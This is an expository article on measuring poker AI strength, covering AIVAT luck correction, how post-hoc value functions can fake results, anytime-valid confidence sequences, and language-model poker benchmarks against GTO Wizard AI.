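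In the spring of 2019, Elias played against five copies of an earlier version of Pluribus and noticed that it bluffed too often, according to a press report quoted by gwern. The researchers then took suggestions from Elias and others, changed the program and retrained it. Elias later said that nobody could find any holes in it, and Quartz quotes Elias as saying that it went from mediocre to world-class in days and weeks. It isn't clear from these accounts how the 5,000 published hands fit into the program's development.

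Someone replying to gwern reported that one professional who took part thought the final version of Pluribus wasn't that strong and definitely had holes. The report is anonymous and second-hand, and several other participants publicly praised the program. But a player can notice a weakness without playing enough hands to profit from it, especially with four other professionals at the table.

### What "superhuman" means here

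Facebook AI defines superhuman performance as beating human opponents, including elite professionals, in the long run. Pluribus very probably met that standard against these players as a group. This doesn't show that it was better than every professional or that it would win at every table.

At a table of six, a positive win rate only means that a player does better than the average of the other five. If five equally good players play against one weak player who loses 250 mbb/hand, each of the five wins 50 mbb/hand on average, about as much as Pluribus did. The result against five professionals therefore doesn't rule out that Pluribus was only as good as the stronger ones and, like them, won from the weaker ones. The individual scores are too noisy to show whether the table had such weak players.

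The games against five copies avoid this problem, because Pluribus's winnings could not come from another human's mistakes. They are fairly good evidence that Pluribus was better than Ferguson and Elias on average, at least at a table full of copies. Against Loeliger, the strongest specialist by reputation, its lead was only half a standard error, so 5,000 hands were too few to tell whether Pluribus was slightly better or slightly worse than him.

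## How the choice of value function can mislead

Pluribus finished behind in chips against five professionals at a time, but ahead after AIVAT correction. Such a result is only as trustworthy as the correction, which depends on a value function that researchers choose. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a corrected score is unbiased for any value function, so a bad choice made before researchers see the hands only reduces precision. If they choose the function afterwards, they can get almost any result they like.

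### Why the function has to come first

In the king-queen hand, the scorer's guesses for the 44 possible river cards raised the agent's result from −1,000 to +330 chips. Suppose the guess for the seven that was dealt were 2,047 chips lower and the other 43 guesses stayed the same. The average guess would fall by 2,047/44, or about 46.5 chips. The correction is the average guess minus the guess for the dealt card, so it would rise by about 2,000 chips, bringing the agent's corrected result to +2,330.

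This guess would not have changed the agent's average score if the scorer had chosen it before the deal. That seven comes once in 44 deals and adds 2,000 chips, while each of the other 43 cards subtracts 46.5 chips, and 43 × 46.5 is also about 2,000. But a scorer who has already seen the river can lower the guess for whichever card came, which adds 2,000 chips to every hand with no losses to offset them.

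The proof by Zinkevich and colleagues averages over the cards that could have come while the value function's guesses stay the same. The function must therefore be fixed, and Burch and colleagues describe AIVAT as using an "arbitrary fixed value function". It can still come from the agent under test. Burch and colleagues took theirs from a strategy that also played in the match, which is safe because the values did not depend on the cards dealt there.

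### How a correction turns into curve fitting

Kim and Sandholm show how much freedom a scorer has by writing the corrected score of a hand *z* as

score(*z*) = *b*(*z*) + Σ *c*ₕ(*z*) θₕ

Here θₕ is the value function's guess for situation *h*, and *b*(*z*) is the part of the score that doesn't depend on the guesses (the raw result, if the scorer corrects only for the cards). The coefficients *c*ₕ(*z*) come from the known probabilities. For the river card above, the coefficient is −43/44 for the card that came and 1/44 for each of the others. The score is therefore linear in the guesses, apart from the constant *b*(*z*).

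Choosing the guesses that minimise the sample variance of the scores is an ordinary least-squares problem, the same calculation that fits a line to points on a graph. White and Bowling trained MIVAT this way, but they fitted at most a few dozen weights and measured the variance on separate hands.

Having too many adjustable numbers can make the variance look smaller than it is. If *k* of them have no real connection with the results of *n* hands, least squares still removes about *k*/*n* of the sample variance by fitting noise. With 5,000 useless numbers and 10,000 hands, the variance would appear to halve. If every situation has its own guess, almost every hand involves guesses that affect no other hand, because the same cards and betting rarely recur. The scorer can then give every hand the same score, which reduces the sample variance to zero.

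The same thing happens outside games. *CUPED on Steroids* (2026), a paper about reducing noise in online experiments, added pure-noise inputs to a regression used as a control variate. The share of variance that the regression seemed to explain rose from 36.9% to 51.5% on the data used to fit it, but fell from 19.9% to 11.0% on held-out data. An analyst who trusted the 51.5% figure would think the correction had halved the data needed, when it had saved about 11%.

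### Every player wins, and every player loses

Kim and Sandholm tested the extreme case on the 10,000 public hands that Pluribus played against five professionals at a time. They corrected only for luck in the cards, and they gave every situation that appeared in the scoring its own adjustable guess, including situations that would have arisen if other cards had been dealt. The exact least-squares calculation didn't fit in their computer's memory, so they used gradient descent, which improves the guesses in small steps.

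The first experiment minimised the sample variance. All 14 players, Pluribus and the 13 professionals, were estimated to win between 2,006 and 2,064 mbb/hand. This is impossible, because one player's winnings are another's losses. Six players winning at that rate would together create about 12 BB per hand from nothing. The figure of 2,000 is also meaningless, because minimising the variance pulls the scores towards a common value without restricting what that value is.

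The standard errors did not show that anything was wrong. Pluribus's standard error was 25 mbb/hand, the same as in the genuine AIVAT result, and its false win rate was more than 80 standard errors above zero.

In the second experiment, Kim and Sandholm optimised each player's t-statistic (the average score divided by its standard error) twice, once to maximise it and once to minimise it. Ten steps of gradient descent were enough to produce apparent proof both that every player had won and that every player had lost. The table shows Pluribus and the professionals with the highest and lowest winning t-statistics, under the aliases they used in the match.

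| Player | Win rate after minimising the variance (mbb/hand) | Standard error | t-statistic when made to win | t-statistic when made to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluribus | 2,062 | 25 | 92.9 | −95.1 |
| MrBlue | 2,062 | 26 | 93.7 | −87.4 |
| Gogo | 2,006 | 113 | 19.6 | −22.7 |

A t-statistic of about 2 is normally enough for significance. The least extreme of the 28 p-values was still below 10⁻⁶³.

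Kim and Sandholm write that they know of no published use of AIVAT that broke the rule, and they do not dispute the Pluribus result. Their experiments show only what a scorer could do.

Requiring the players' scores to add up to zero would prevent them all from coming out as winners, but the scorer could still choose which players win and which lose.

In practice, a researcher is more likely to try several sensible value functions and report the one with the most pleasing result. Kim and Sandholm also tried functions trained in ordinary ways. With every hand counted equally, these gave estimates of Pluribus's win rate from −98 to −25 mbb/hand on the same hands, which suggests how much the choice of function can change the result. Suppose an agent's true win rate is zero and a researcher tries five functions. If the five estimates were independent, the chance that at least one would pass a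 one-tailed test at the 5% level would be 23%. Estimates from the same hands are correlated, so the real chance would be lower, but still above 5%.

### Giving uncertain scores less weight

Kim and Sandholm also propose a way to make better use of an imperfect value function. A function trained on old hands is more reliable in familiar situations than in unusual ones, and some statistical models report how uncertain each guess is. Because the score is linear in the guesses, their uncertainty carries through to the score by a standard formula:

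Var(score) = Σ Σ *c*_g *c*ₕ Cov(θ_g, θₕ)

The sums run over all pairs of situations *g* and *h*. Each hand then gets a weight of 1/Var(score), a method called inverse-variance weighting. If two independent scores have variances of 1 and 9, their simple average has a variance of 2.5. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 reduce the variance to 0.9.

They tried this on the Pluribus hands with a Gaussian process, a model that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty. They divided the hands into ten groups and scored each group with a function trained on the other nine, so no hand was used to fit its own correction. The table also includes White and Bowling's linear method and a Bayesian ridge regression, which also gives its uncertainty. The last column is calculated from the standard errors.

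| Value function | Weighting | Pluribus's win rate (mbb/hand) | Standard error | Hands needed compared with raw results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw results) | equal | −70 | 88 | – |
| White and Bowling's method | equal | −98 | 85 | 7% fewer |
| Gaussian process | equal | −25 | 99 | 27% more |
| Gaussian process | inverse variance | −22 | 75 | 27% fewer |
| Bayesian ridge | equal | −80 | 83 | 11% fewer |
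| Bayesian ridge | inverse variance | 0 | 74 | 29% fewer |

Weighting cut the Gaussian process's standard error from 99 to 75, and Kim and Sandholm report that this reduces the number of hands needed by 43%. That figure is relative to their unweighted correction, which was worse than no correction. Compared with the raw standard error of 88, the reduction is 27%. Kim and Sandholm trained each Gaussian process on only 1,000 hands to save computing time, and they acknowledge that its predictions were poor in some situations.

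Even that figure depends on how well the model estimates its own uncertainty. Kim and Sandholm calculate the standard error by dividing a weighted standard deviation by the square root of the full number of hands. This works if noisier hands get proportionally less weight. If the weights are unrelated to the noise, the formula doesn't account for the information lost by giving some hands less weight. For example, if half the hands had nine times the weight of the others but were equally noisy, the true standard error would be 28% higher than reported, or 96 instead of 75.

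### When the weighting is unbiased

Weighting can also shift the average. For a large number of hands, Kim and Sandholm show that the bias is approximately

Cov(*w*, score) / E[*w*]

where *w* is a hand's weight. It vanishes when the weights are uncorrelated with the scores, and in particular when they are independent of them. Suppose an agent averages +100 mbb in half of its hands and −100 in the other half, so its true win rate is zero. If the good half gets three times the weight, the estimate is +50.

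This bias can arise even if the uncertainty of a guess depends only on the description of the situation, because the description can itself be related to the result. Kim and Sandholm argue that their models avoid the bias because the uncertainty doesn't depend on the result, but their descriptions include the size of the pot, and they multiply the measures of hand strength by it. In models of this kind, larger inputs usually mean larger uncertainty, so hands with big pots probably get less weight. If an agent does worse in big pots than in small ones, the weighted average will overstate its performance.

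Their results give some reason for concern, because the estimated bias was 80 mbb/hand for Bayesian ridge and for a third, closely related model, though only 3 for the Gaussian process. Some of the 80 may be due to chance. If the weighted average were as efficient as the theory assumes, the gap between the two averages would have a standard error of about 38, so 80 would be roughly two standard errors. Subtracting the estimated bias helps little, because it approximately restores the unweighted estimate and most of its noise.

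Kim and Sandholm doubt that a player could exploit the weighting, because the player would have to predict how confident the scorer's function will be. But an agent could benefit from it without trying to. The agent in the earlier example wins 0.6 BB in 299 hands out of 300 and loses 200 BB in the other, for a true win rate of −69 mbb/hand. If the big pot counted only a quarter as much as the small ones, the agent would appear to win 432 mbb/hand. Inverse-variance weighting may be useful for comparing versions of a program during development, but an equally weighted average is safer as the main result of a match.

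### Safeguards

The simplest protection is to freeze the value function before the match and publish it, or at least a digital fingerprint of the file, so that others can later confirm that nobody changed it. The match results played no part in DeepStack's value function, because Moravčík and colleagues trained its main networks on 10 million randomly generated situations from the turn and 1 million from the flop, with values calculated by computer. They also released the hands from the match.

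The record for Pluribus is less complete. Brown and Sandholm released the hands too, but in describing AIVAT they wrote only that it works with "arbitrary values" for each action, not which values they used. Nothing suggests that they chose the values after the hands were played, but readers can't check this. Anyone who scores those hands today also has to be careful not to let the results, which have been public since 2019, influence their choice of values.

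Researchers who have no suitable value function in advance can train one on separate hands. If hands are scarce, they can split the hands into groups and score each group with a function trained on the others, as Kim and Sandholm did. Statisticians call this cross-fitting. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016) shows in a simulation that cross-fitting removes the bias caused by overfitting. *Control Variates for Slate Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) shows that even estimating the weights of control variates from the data they correct can cause bias in small samples, and that cross-fitting avoids this bias. Cross-fitting would also remove the small bias in the Baseline method. Researchers can also train the function only on earlier hands in the same match, as Li and colleagues do.

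Li and colleagues recommend publishing the corrected score of every hand, together with the value function or its training procedure. They also recommend confirming that a frozen function was not trained on the hands it scores, and releasing the raw results where possible. With only the corrected scores, others can recalculate the average and its interval, but they can't tell whether someone tuned the correction.

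When raw results are available, readers can also compare them with the corrected ones. The corrections should average zero, so the raw and corrected win rates should differ only by chance. The standard error of the difference is at most the sum of the two separate standard errors. In Kim and Sandholm's first experiment, the correction moved Pluribus's win rate from −70 to +2,062. That is a difference of at least 18 standard errors, far too large to be chance, so the correction must be false. DeepStack's raw and corrected win rates, 492 and 486 mbb/hand, easily pass this check.

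However, the check can't detect careful tuning. In a match as noisy as Pluribus's, the gap between raw and corrected results typically varies by about 84 mbb/hand even when the value function is chosen honestly. A researcher could choose a function that adds 50 mbb/hand, as much as a strong professional hopes to win, and comparing the corrected results with the raw ones would probably not reveal it.

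## Stopping a match early without creating false winners

Even with an honestly chosen value function, organisers can get a false result by choosing when to stop. The usual 95% interval is designed for matches whose length is set in advance. If organisers check it after every hand and stop once it excludes zero, they will often declare a winner between equal players. However, fixing the length in advance can waste a lot of play. Libratus's opponents had to finish all 120,000 hands, however early its lead became decisive.

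### Why repeated checks mislead

If two players are equally good, a 95% interval excludes zero in about 5% of matches of any fixed length. An organiser who checks the interval repeatedly during a match gets a false result if it excludes zero at any check, so each new check adds to the risk. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that testing a medical trial's data ten times as they came in raised the false-positive rate from 5% to nearly 20%.

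With no limit on the number of hands, a false result is certain. The ordinary interval excludes zero when the total winnings pass 1.96σ√*n*. The law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about random sums, implies that in an endless match luck alone repeatedly brings the total to about σ√(2*n* log log *n*), where log is the natural logarithm. The factor √(2 log log *n*) grows very slowly but without limit, so the total eventually passes any fixed multiple of σ√*n*. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016), a paper about online experiments, also notes that the false-positive rate approaches 100% as an experiment's maximum length grows.

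Li and colleagues measured the effect with real poker hands. They took 71,439 AIVAT-corrected results from 15 agents built on language models and shifted each agent's results to average zero, so that no agent had a true edge. From this pool they drew 2,000 artificial matches of 5,000 hands. They then checked the ordinary interval after every hand from the 30th onwards and stopped when it excluded zero. This produced a false finding of a nonzero win rate in 1,227 matches, or 61%, and half of these findings came within 59 hands. With matches of 1,000 hands, the share was still 51%.

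Such a verdict is very weak evidence. When Li and colleagues added a true edge of 50 mbb/hand, the same rule found a difference in 87% of matches. A player with a professional's edge would therefore get this verdict only about 1.4 times as often as a player with no edge.

### Intervals that allow any stopping time

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each hand, that keeps its stated error rate however often one looks and whenever one stops. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, trace the idea back to work by Darling and Robbins in 1967. If μ is the true win rate, *I*ₜ the interval after *t* hands and α the permitted error rate, the two kinds of interval promise different things:

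ordinary interval: for each *t*, P(μ is in *I*ₜ) ≥ 1 − α

confidence sequence: P(μ is in *I*ₜ for every *t*) ≥ 1 − α

At α = 0.05, ordinary intervals can miss μ in 5% of matches at hand 100 and in a different 5% at hand 1,000. With a confidence sequence, at most 5% of matches ever produce an interval that misses μ, so the organisers can stop whenever they like, or continue after planning to stop.

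*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) explains the method in terms of gambling. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on each hand at odds that would be fair if the true win rate were *m*. If the win rate is *m*, the gambler cannot expect a profit, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. If the gambler reaches $20, we can rule out *m* with 95% confidence, no matter when it happens. The confidence sequence contains every value of *m* that such bets have not ruled out.

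The freedom to stop early makes the intervals wider. Howard and colleagues found that one of their sequences stayed less than twice as wide as the ordinary interval over a very large range of sample sizes. That extra width can mean playing up to four times as many hands for the same precision, so a match of fixed length needs fewer hands if the organisers already know how many to play.

### The asymptotic sequence

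AV-AIVAT, short for anytime-valid AIVAT, applies confidence sequences to AIVAT-corrected results. Li and colleagues mainly use an asymptotic sequence, which Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference*. Its half-width after *t* hands is

σ̂ √[ (2(*t*ρ² + 1)/(*t*²ρ²)) · log(√(*t*ρ² + 1)/α) ]

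Here σ̂ is the standard deviation measured so far, and ρ is a constant that the organisers choose in advance to make the interval narrowest around a particular match length. Li and colleagues usually set ρ² to 2 log(1/α)/1,000, which suits matches of about 1,000 hands. As in the ordinary interval, the half-width is a multiple of the standard error, but the multiplier is larger than 1.96 and changes with the number of hands played.

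| Hands played | Multiplier in place of 1.96 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4.15 |
| 1,000 | 3.04 |
| 10,000 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 3.52 |

The wider interval matters little when the edge is large. DeepStack won 486 mbb/hand with a corrected standard deviation of 4.3 BB, so the sequence would typically have excluded zero after about 740 of the 44,852 hands played. With ρ tuned for a longer match, Libratus would have needed about 78,000 of its 120,000 hands. These early stops would tend to overstate the win rate, as significant results from matches that are too short do, so the organisers should report the whole interval.

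Like the ordinary interval, this sequence relies on an approximation that improves as the match gets longer. For the approximation to hold, extreme results must not be too common, and σ̂ must settle close to the true standard deviation. Waudby-Smith and colleagues proved a version that covers the average of the true win rates so far, so it can be used when the win rate changes during a match, as it may against people who learn as they play.

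### The exact sequence and its width floor

Li and colleagues also use an empirical-Bernstein sequence from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which is valid at every length without approximation. It requires a constant true win rate and a bound *B*, known in advance, that no single result can exceed in either direction. The scorer first converts each result *Y*ₛ to a number between 0 and 1, *Z*ₛ = (*Y*ₛ + *B*)/(2*B*). The half-width, in the original units, is

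2*B* · [log(2/α) + Σ (*Z*ₛ − *m*ₛ)² (−log(1 − λₛ) − λₛ)] / Σ λₛ

The sums run over the *t* hands so far. The scorer uses only the hands before hand *s* to choose *m*ₛ, a forecast of *Z*ₛ, and λₛ, the size of the gambler's bet. The centre of the interval is an average of the results, weighted by the bets.

Li and colleagues limit each bet to ½, so the bets add up to at most *t*/2. The sum in the numerator cannot be negative, which means that the half-width can never be smaller than

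2*B* · log(2/α)/(*t*/2) = 4*B* · log(2/α)/*t*

With *B* = 200 BB and α = 0.05, this floor is 2,951/*t* BB, so reaching ±1 BB takes at least 2,952 hands, even if every corrected result is identical. The method has to allow for a 200 BB loss that hasn't happened yet, and playing more hands is the only way to show that such losses are rare. Raising the limit on bets to ¾, which Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also consider reasonable, would lower the floor by only a third.

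### Learning the value function during the match

The scorer may improve the value function between hands. For example, after the unlucky seven in the king-queen hand, the scorer may lower the guess for such cards before the next hand but must score the hand just played with the old guess.

The next card doesn't depend on what the scorer learned from earlier hands. Given those hands, the value function is fixed and the corrections average zero, just as they do with a function chosen before the match. If *Y*ₜ is the corrected result of hand *t*, then

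E[*Y*ₜ | hands 1 to *t* − 1] = μ

This fails if hand *t* influences its own correction, which is how Kim and Sandholm made every player appear to win.

Li and colleagues tested this kind of learning in Leduc hold'em. They began with values that wrongly assumed the opponent chose every action at random, then re-estimated the opponent's habits each time the number of hands doubled. Learning removed about 80% of the extra variance that the wrong values caused. To reach ±0.1 chips, the median match needed 3,078 hands with the original values, 2,280 with learning and 1,786 with exact values, so learning avoided more than half of the extra hands that the wrong values required. Learning is slower in rare situations, because the scorer has few examples of them.

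### 74 times fewer hands, or 1.37?

Each of the 15 agents played 4,028 to 5,000 hands against the program behind the benchmark by Provost and colleagues. Li and colleagues shuffled each agent's hands 200 times and recorded when each sequence first reached a half-width of 1 BB, with and without the AIVAT correction. The median variance ratio was 54, but the number of hands saved depended heavily on the sequence.

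| Sequence | Median reduction in hands needed for ±1 BB | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic | 74 times | 55 to 98 |
| Exact | 1.37 times | 1.24 to 1.56 |

The gain with the exact sequence is small because of the width floor. However little the corrected results varied, they could not reach ±1 BB before hand 2,952, and the raw results took only about a third longer.

The factor of 74 probably overstates what the asymptotic sequence saves. It is larger than the variance ratio, even though the formula uses a larger multiplier for short matches. With the true standard deviations, a variance ratio of 54 would produce a saving factor below 40 in matches of this length.

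The likely reason is that corrected matches often stopped before a big pot occurred. The median stop for a half-width of 0.5 BB came after 56.5 hands, and the measured standard deviation must have been about 0.75 BB for the formula to stop there. *PokerSkill* reports standard errors for similar agents over at least 5,000 hands, and these imply standard deviations of about 1.5 to 4.5 BB. The same precision would then take roughly 130 to 760 hands. As in Gaia Freire's short match against DeepStack, the interval was narrow partly because the rare large results were missing.

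### False alarms

This weakness also produces false winners. In the 2,000 artificial matches without a true edge, the asymptotic sequence excluded zero at some point in 208 (10.4%), about twice the intended rate. Most of these errors came early, since the rate was already 8.65% in matches of 1,000 hands. In a separate test, Li and colleagues resampled each agent's hands separately and found an average error rate of 7.1% across raw and corrected results. The rate was 12.4% for the corrected results alone, which implies only 1.8% for the raw ones.

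A rate of 10.4% is still much lower than 61%. The ordinary interval gave false verdicts in 1,227 matches. When Li and colleagues applied the asymptotic sequence at the hand where each of those matches had stopped, it excluded zero in only one. Within 5,000 hands, the sequence also detected a real edge of 100 mbb/hand in 81% of matches, after a median of about 960 hands, and an edge of 200 mbb/hand in all matches, after a median of about 173 hands.

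Organisers could reduce false alarms by waiting longer before the first check or using a smaller α, as long as they choose these settings using hands from outside the match. Li and colleagues did this in Leduc hold'em, using 400 simulated matches to choose the settings and 400 new ones to test them. The sequence then excluded the true win rate in at most 2% of matches. But a Leduc player cannot lose more than 13 chips on a hand, so settings that work there may not be strict enough for no-limit hold'em.

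### Checking against a known win rate

Li and colleagues also calculated the true win rate between two Leduc programs, simulated 400 matches of 4,000 hands between them, and counted how often each sequence missed the true value.

| Sequence | Matches that missed the true value, raw results | Matches that missed it, corrected results |
|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic | 15 (3.75%) | 9 (2.25%) |
| Exact | 2 (0.5%) | 0 |

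To use the exact sequence, they first had to prove a bound on the corrected results. Most of the changes in the value function cancel, as in the earlier Leduc hand, leaving only those at the opponent's actions. The opponent acts at most four times in a hand, and each action can change the guess by up to 26 chips. The bound is therefore 13 + 4 × 26 = 117 chips.

That large bound makes the exact interval wide. After 4,000 corrected hands, its half-width was 0.435 chips, less than 1% above the floor, while the asymptotic formula gives about 0.07. Raw results have a bound of 13 chips and, with the bets that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend, would give an exact half-width of roughly 0.2, so AIVAT would have widened the exact interval over 4,000 hands.

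In no-limit hold'em with 200 BB stacks, no raw result can exceed 200 BB. The largest corrected result among the 71,439 hands was about 154 BB, but nobody has proved that 200 BB is a limit for corrected results. The exact figures for no-limit hold'em therefore show how the method behaves, but they carry no guarantee.

Li and colleagues' general bound is the raw bound plus twice the largest possible guess for each correction. If guesses are limited to 200 BB and a hand has at most ten corrections, the bound would be 4,200 BB, and the floor alone would require about 62,000 hands to reach ±1 BB.

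### What a precision of ±50 mbb/hand would take

A half-width of 1 BB per hand is 20 times what a professional hopes to win. Even a player who always folds loses less than that, so an interval that wide around their result would still include zero.

To compare strong players, researchers need a margin of error closer to ±50 mbb/hand. The table gives the number of hands required for a fixed-length match and for the asymptotic sequence with two choices of ρ.

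| Per-hand standard deviation | Fixed length | Sequence tuned for 1,000 hands | Sequence tuned for the length needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 BB, corrected | 3,500 | 9,200 | 8,300 |
| 4.5 BB, corrected | 31,000 | 100,000 | 75,000 |
| 25 BB, raw | 960,000 | 4.0 million | 2.3 million |

AIVAT still greatly reduces the number of hands needed, but evaluations at this precision take far more than the few dozen hands in the ±1 BB experiments. *PokerSkill* reports that its agents cost $0.07 to $0.30 per hand to run, so 100,000 hands would cost $7,000 to $30,000. The exact sequence would need at least 59,000 hands even if someone proved a bound of 200 BB for corrected results, and about 1.2 million with a bound of 4,200 BB.

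### What to publish

Others can recheck a decision to stop early without playing new hands if the organisers publish enough detail. Besides the corrected score of every hand, Li and colleagues recommend releasing the following.

| What to publish | What others can check |
|---|---|
| The order of the hands up to the stop, with missing hands marked | Whether the average and the interval use the right hands |
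| The stopping rule, the first hand at which it applied and the hand at which the match stopped | Whether the organisers followed their rule |
| The confidence level, ρ, the rule for choosing bets and any other settings | Whether the interval matches the stated method |
| The bound *B* and where it came from | Whether the exact guarantee applies |
| Each version of a value function that changed during the match, and the hands used to train it | Whether any hand influenced its own correction |

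In their first Leduc experiment, Li and colleagues planned to use 13 chips, the bound for uncorrected results, but some corrected results exceeded it. They switched to 22 chips, the largest observed value rounded up. A bound taken from the data cannot support an exact guarantee, so they labelled that analysis descriptive and later repeated the experiment with the proven bound of 117 chips.

These records don't reveal whether someone played several matches and published only the best one. A public leaderboard has a similar problem even if everyone is honest. If 40 break-even agents each independently have a 5% chance of a false result, there is an 87% chance of at least one. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) addresses this for models that answer the same test questions. Its method gives each model a range of possible ranks, and the error rate applies to all the models together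 at every point in the evaluation.

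## Testing language models at poker

Stopping early matters most for language models, because every extra hand costs money. A language model reads a description of the hand and often reasons at length before each action. *PokerSkill* reports a cost of $0.07 to $0.30 per hand. At that rate, the 960,000 raw hands needed for a half-width of 50 mbb/hand would cost $67,000 to $288,000 for one model. They would also take years to play. In a test by Provost and colleagues, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting took 636 hours to play 5,000 hands, or almost eight minutes per hand.

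Language models' results are also harder to correct for luck, because the models' action probabilities are usually unknown. A scorer could estimate them by giving the model the same decision many times, but that would multiply the number of queries. Averaging over the model's private cards would also require asking how it would have played hundreds of other hands. Practical corrections therefore rely on the cards and on an opponent whose strategy is known, which is enough information to use AIVAT.

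### The GTO Wizard Benchmark

The company GTO Wizard sells tools for studying poker (GTO stands for "game theory optimal"). Its program, GTO Wizard AI, learned by playing against itself and calculates a near-equilibrium strategy during each hand. In March 2026, Provost and colleagues at the company opened the program to researchers as a standard opponent.

Each language model played 5,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em with stacks of 200 big blinds. It received the state of the hand as text and returned an action with a short explanation. It had no calculator or other tools.

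GPT-5.4 finished 29 BB per 100 hands ahead in chips, or about 1,450 BB in total, but its corrected result was a loss of 17.8 BB per 100 hands. Averaging over all the cards GTO Wizard AI could have held reduced the gain to 5.5 BB per 100 hands. The scorer then subtracted 9.6 for luck in the model's own cards and the public cards, and 13.8 for luck in GTO Wizard AI's random choices.

Claude Opus 4.6 also finished ahead in chips but lost after correction for luck. GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard* states that no major language model has won, which is true only of the corrected results.

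| Agent | Corrected win rate (BB/100) | 95% half-width | Raw result (BB/100) | Cost per hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 | 3.0 or 6.0 | −26.3 | $0.21 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 | 3.7 or 7.3 | +29.1 | $0.38 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −18.2 | 3.9 or 7.6 | −22.2 | $0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 8.6 | +20.9 | $0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | 10.1 | −12.5 | $0.03 |
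| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 | 7.5 | −44.7 | $0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 4.5 | −30.4 | $0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −39.2 | 9.6 | −24.7 | $0.02 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 | 12.5 | −53.2 | $0.01 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | 6.9 or 13.5 | −54.9 | – |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 | 15.1 | −85.7 | $0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −60.9 | 15.0 | −58.7 | $0.01 |
| Always fold | −64.6 | 3.3 | −63.1 | – |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | −107.9 | 9.1 or 17.8 | −159.1 | $0.003 |
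| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 25.6 | −173.1 | $0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −189.7 | 15.3 or 29.9 | −190.2 | $0.001 |

Some rows have two half-widths because the published figures are ambiguous. For most agents, the margin in the main results is 1.96 times the standard deviation listed in the appendix, as expected for a 95% interval. For the GPT-5 models, the two numbers are the same, so they could be standard errors or half-widths. The smaller half-widths are probably right, because the appendix ranks agents by the lower end of their 95% intervals and puts GPT-5.4 without reasoning above the agent that always folds. That order is correct only if 6.9 is already a half-width.

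### Which differences are real

The differences among the top five entries are not significant with either set of half-widths. The three GPT entries at the top are significantly ahead of every Gemini model, although some of these differences would not remain significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons. Reasoning clearly helped GPT-5.4, which lost 40 fewer BB per 100 hands with it than without. But GPT-5.3 cost almost four times as much at the extra-high setting as at the high one, with no significant improvement.

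GPT-5.4 without reasoning, Grok 4 and GPT-4o did not do significantly better than folding every hand. GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 Nano did significantly worse.

Finding out which of the top two models is better would be expensive. If the true gap is the observed 1.8 BB per 100 hands, each model would have to play about 72,000 to 280,000 hands for an 80% chance of a significant result, depending on which half-widths are right. At the models' costs per hand, that is roughly $43,000 to $165,000.

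The models are weak partly because they misread their cards. Provost and colleagues found that even GPT-5.3 mistook suited cards for unsuited ones, or the reverse, in about 2% of its holdings. They also found that it re-raised before the flop only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent could tell what it held. The benchmark doesn't measure how much the model could lose through this habit.

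### How much AIVAT saved

Provost and colleagues say that AIVAT cuts the standard deviation to a third, so a test needs about a tenth as many hands. *PokerSkill* reports a roughly 30-fold reduction in hands against the same opponent, and Li and colleagues measured a median variance ratio of 54.

The benchmark's own results suggest that ten is too low. Across the 15 language-model entries, the raw and corrected win rates typically differed by 25 BB per 100 hands, a rough measure of the luck AIVAT removed. The typical standard error after correction was about 5, so the variance ratio was around (25² + 5²)/5² = 26, although 15 runs give only a rough estimate. The ratio is useful for planning, but it doesn't affect the published intervals, which depend only on the spread of the corrected results.

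For the agent that always folds, AIVAT added noise. In almost every hand, this agent either lost half a big blind or a full one, or won half a big blind because GTO Wizard AI folded first. The standard error of its raw result over 5,000 hands should be about 0.6 BB per 100 hands, but after correction it was 1.7. This is probably because the value function assumes sensible play for the rest of the hand, so AIVAT corrects for good and bad cards that the agent would have folded anyway.

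### The company's interest in the result

GTO Wizard benefits commercially if its program looks unbeatable. The program is proprietary, so outsiders can't recalculate the corrected scores, but they can compare them with the raw ones. On average, the 15 raw win rates were 2.5 BB per 100 hands lower than the corrected ones, and luck alone could easily produce a gap of 6 or 7. The comparison therefore gives no sign that the corrections favoured the company's program.

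The claim that GTO Wizard AI is the strongest agent in no-limit hold'em has less support. It relies on a 2022 match in which GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot by 19.4 ± 4.1 BB per 100 hands over 150,000 hands. Even if 4.1 is a standard error and not the half-width of a confidence interval, the win is 4.7 standard errors above zero, so GTO Wizard AI was almost certainly better than Slumbot. But the 2016 version of Slumbot lost heavily to Lisý and Bowling's attacker, and beating Slumbot is little evidence of how GTO Wizard AI would do against Libratus or DeepStack.

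### PokerSkill: adding rules written by experts

*PokerSkill* (May 2026) tested whether language models play better with expert guidance. Before each decision, ordinary code classifies the situation, including the strength of the hand, the public cards and the betting so far, and selects advice that experienced players wrote for such situations. The code also sets a limit on how much betting each hand can support and uses it to narrow the choice of actions. The language model then chooses from the remaining actions.

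Each agent played at least 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI. The results below are in mbb/hand.

| Agent | Ordinary prompt | With the expert rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |
| Rules without a language model | – | −132 ± 19 |

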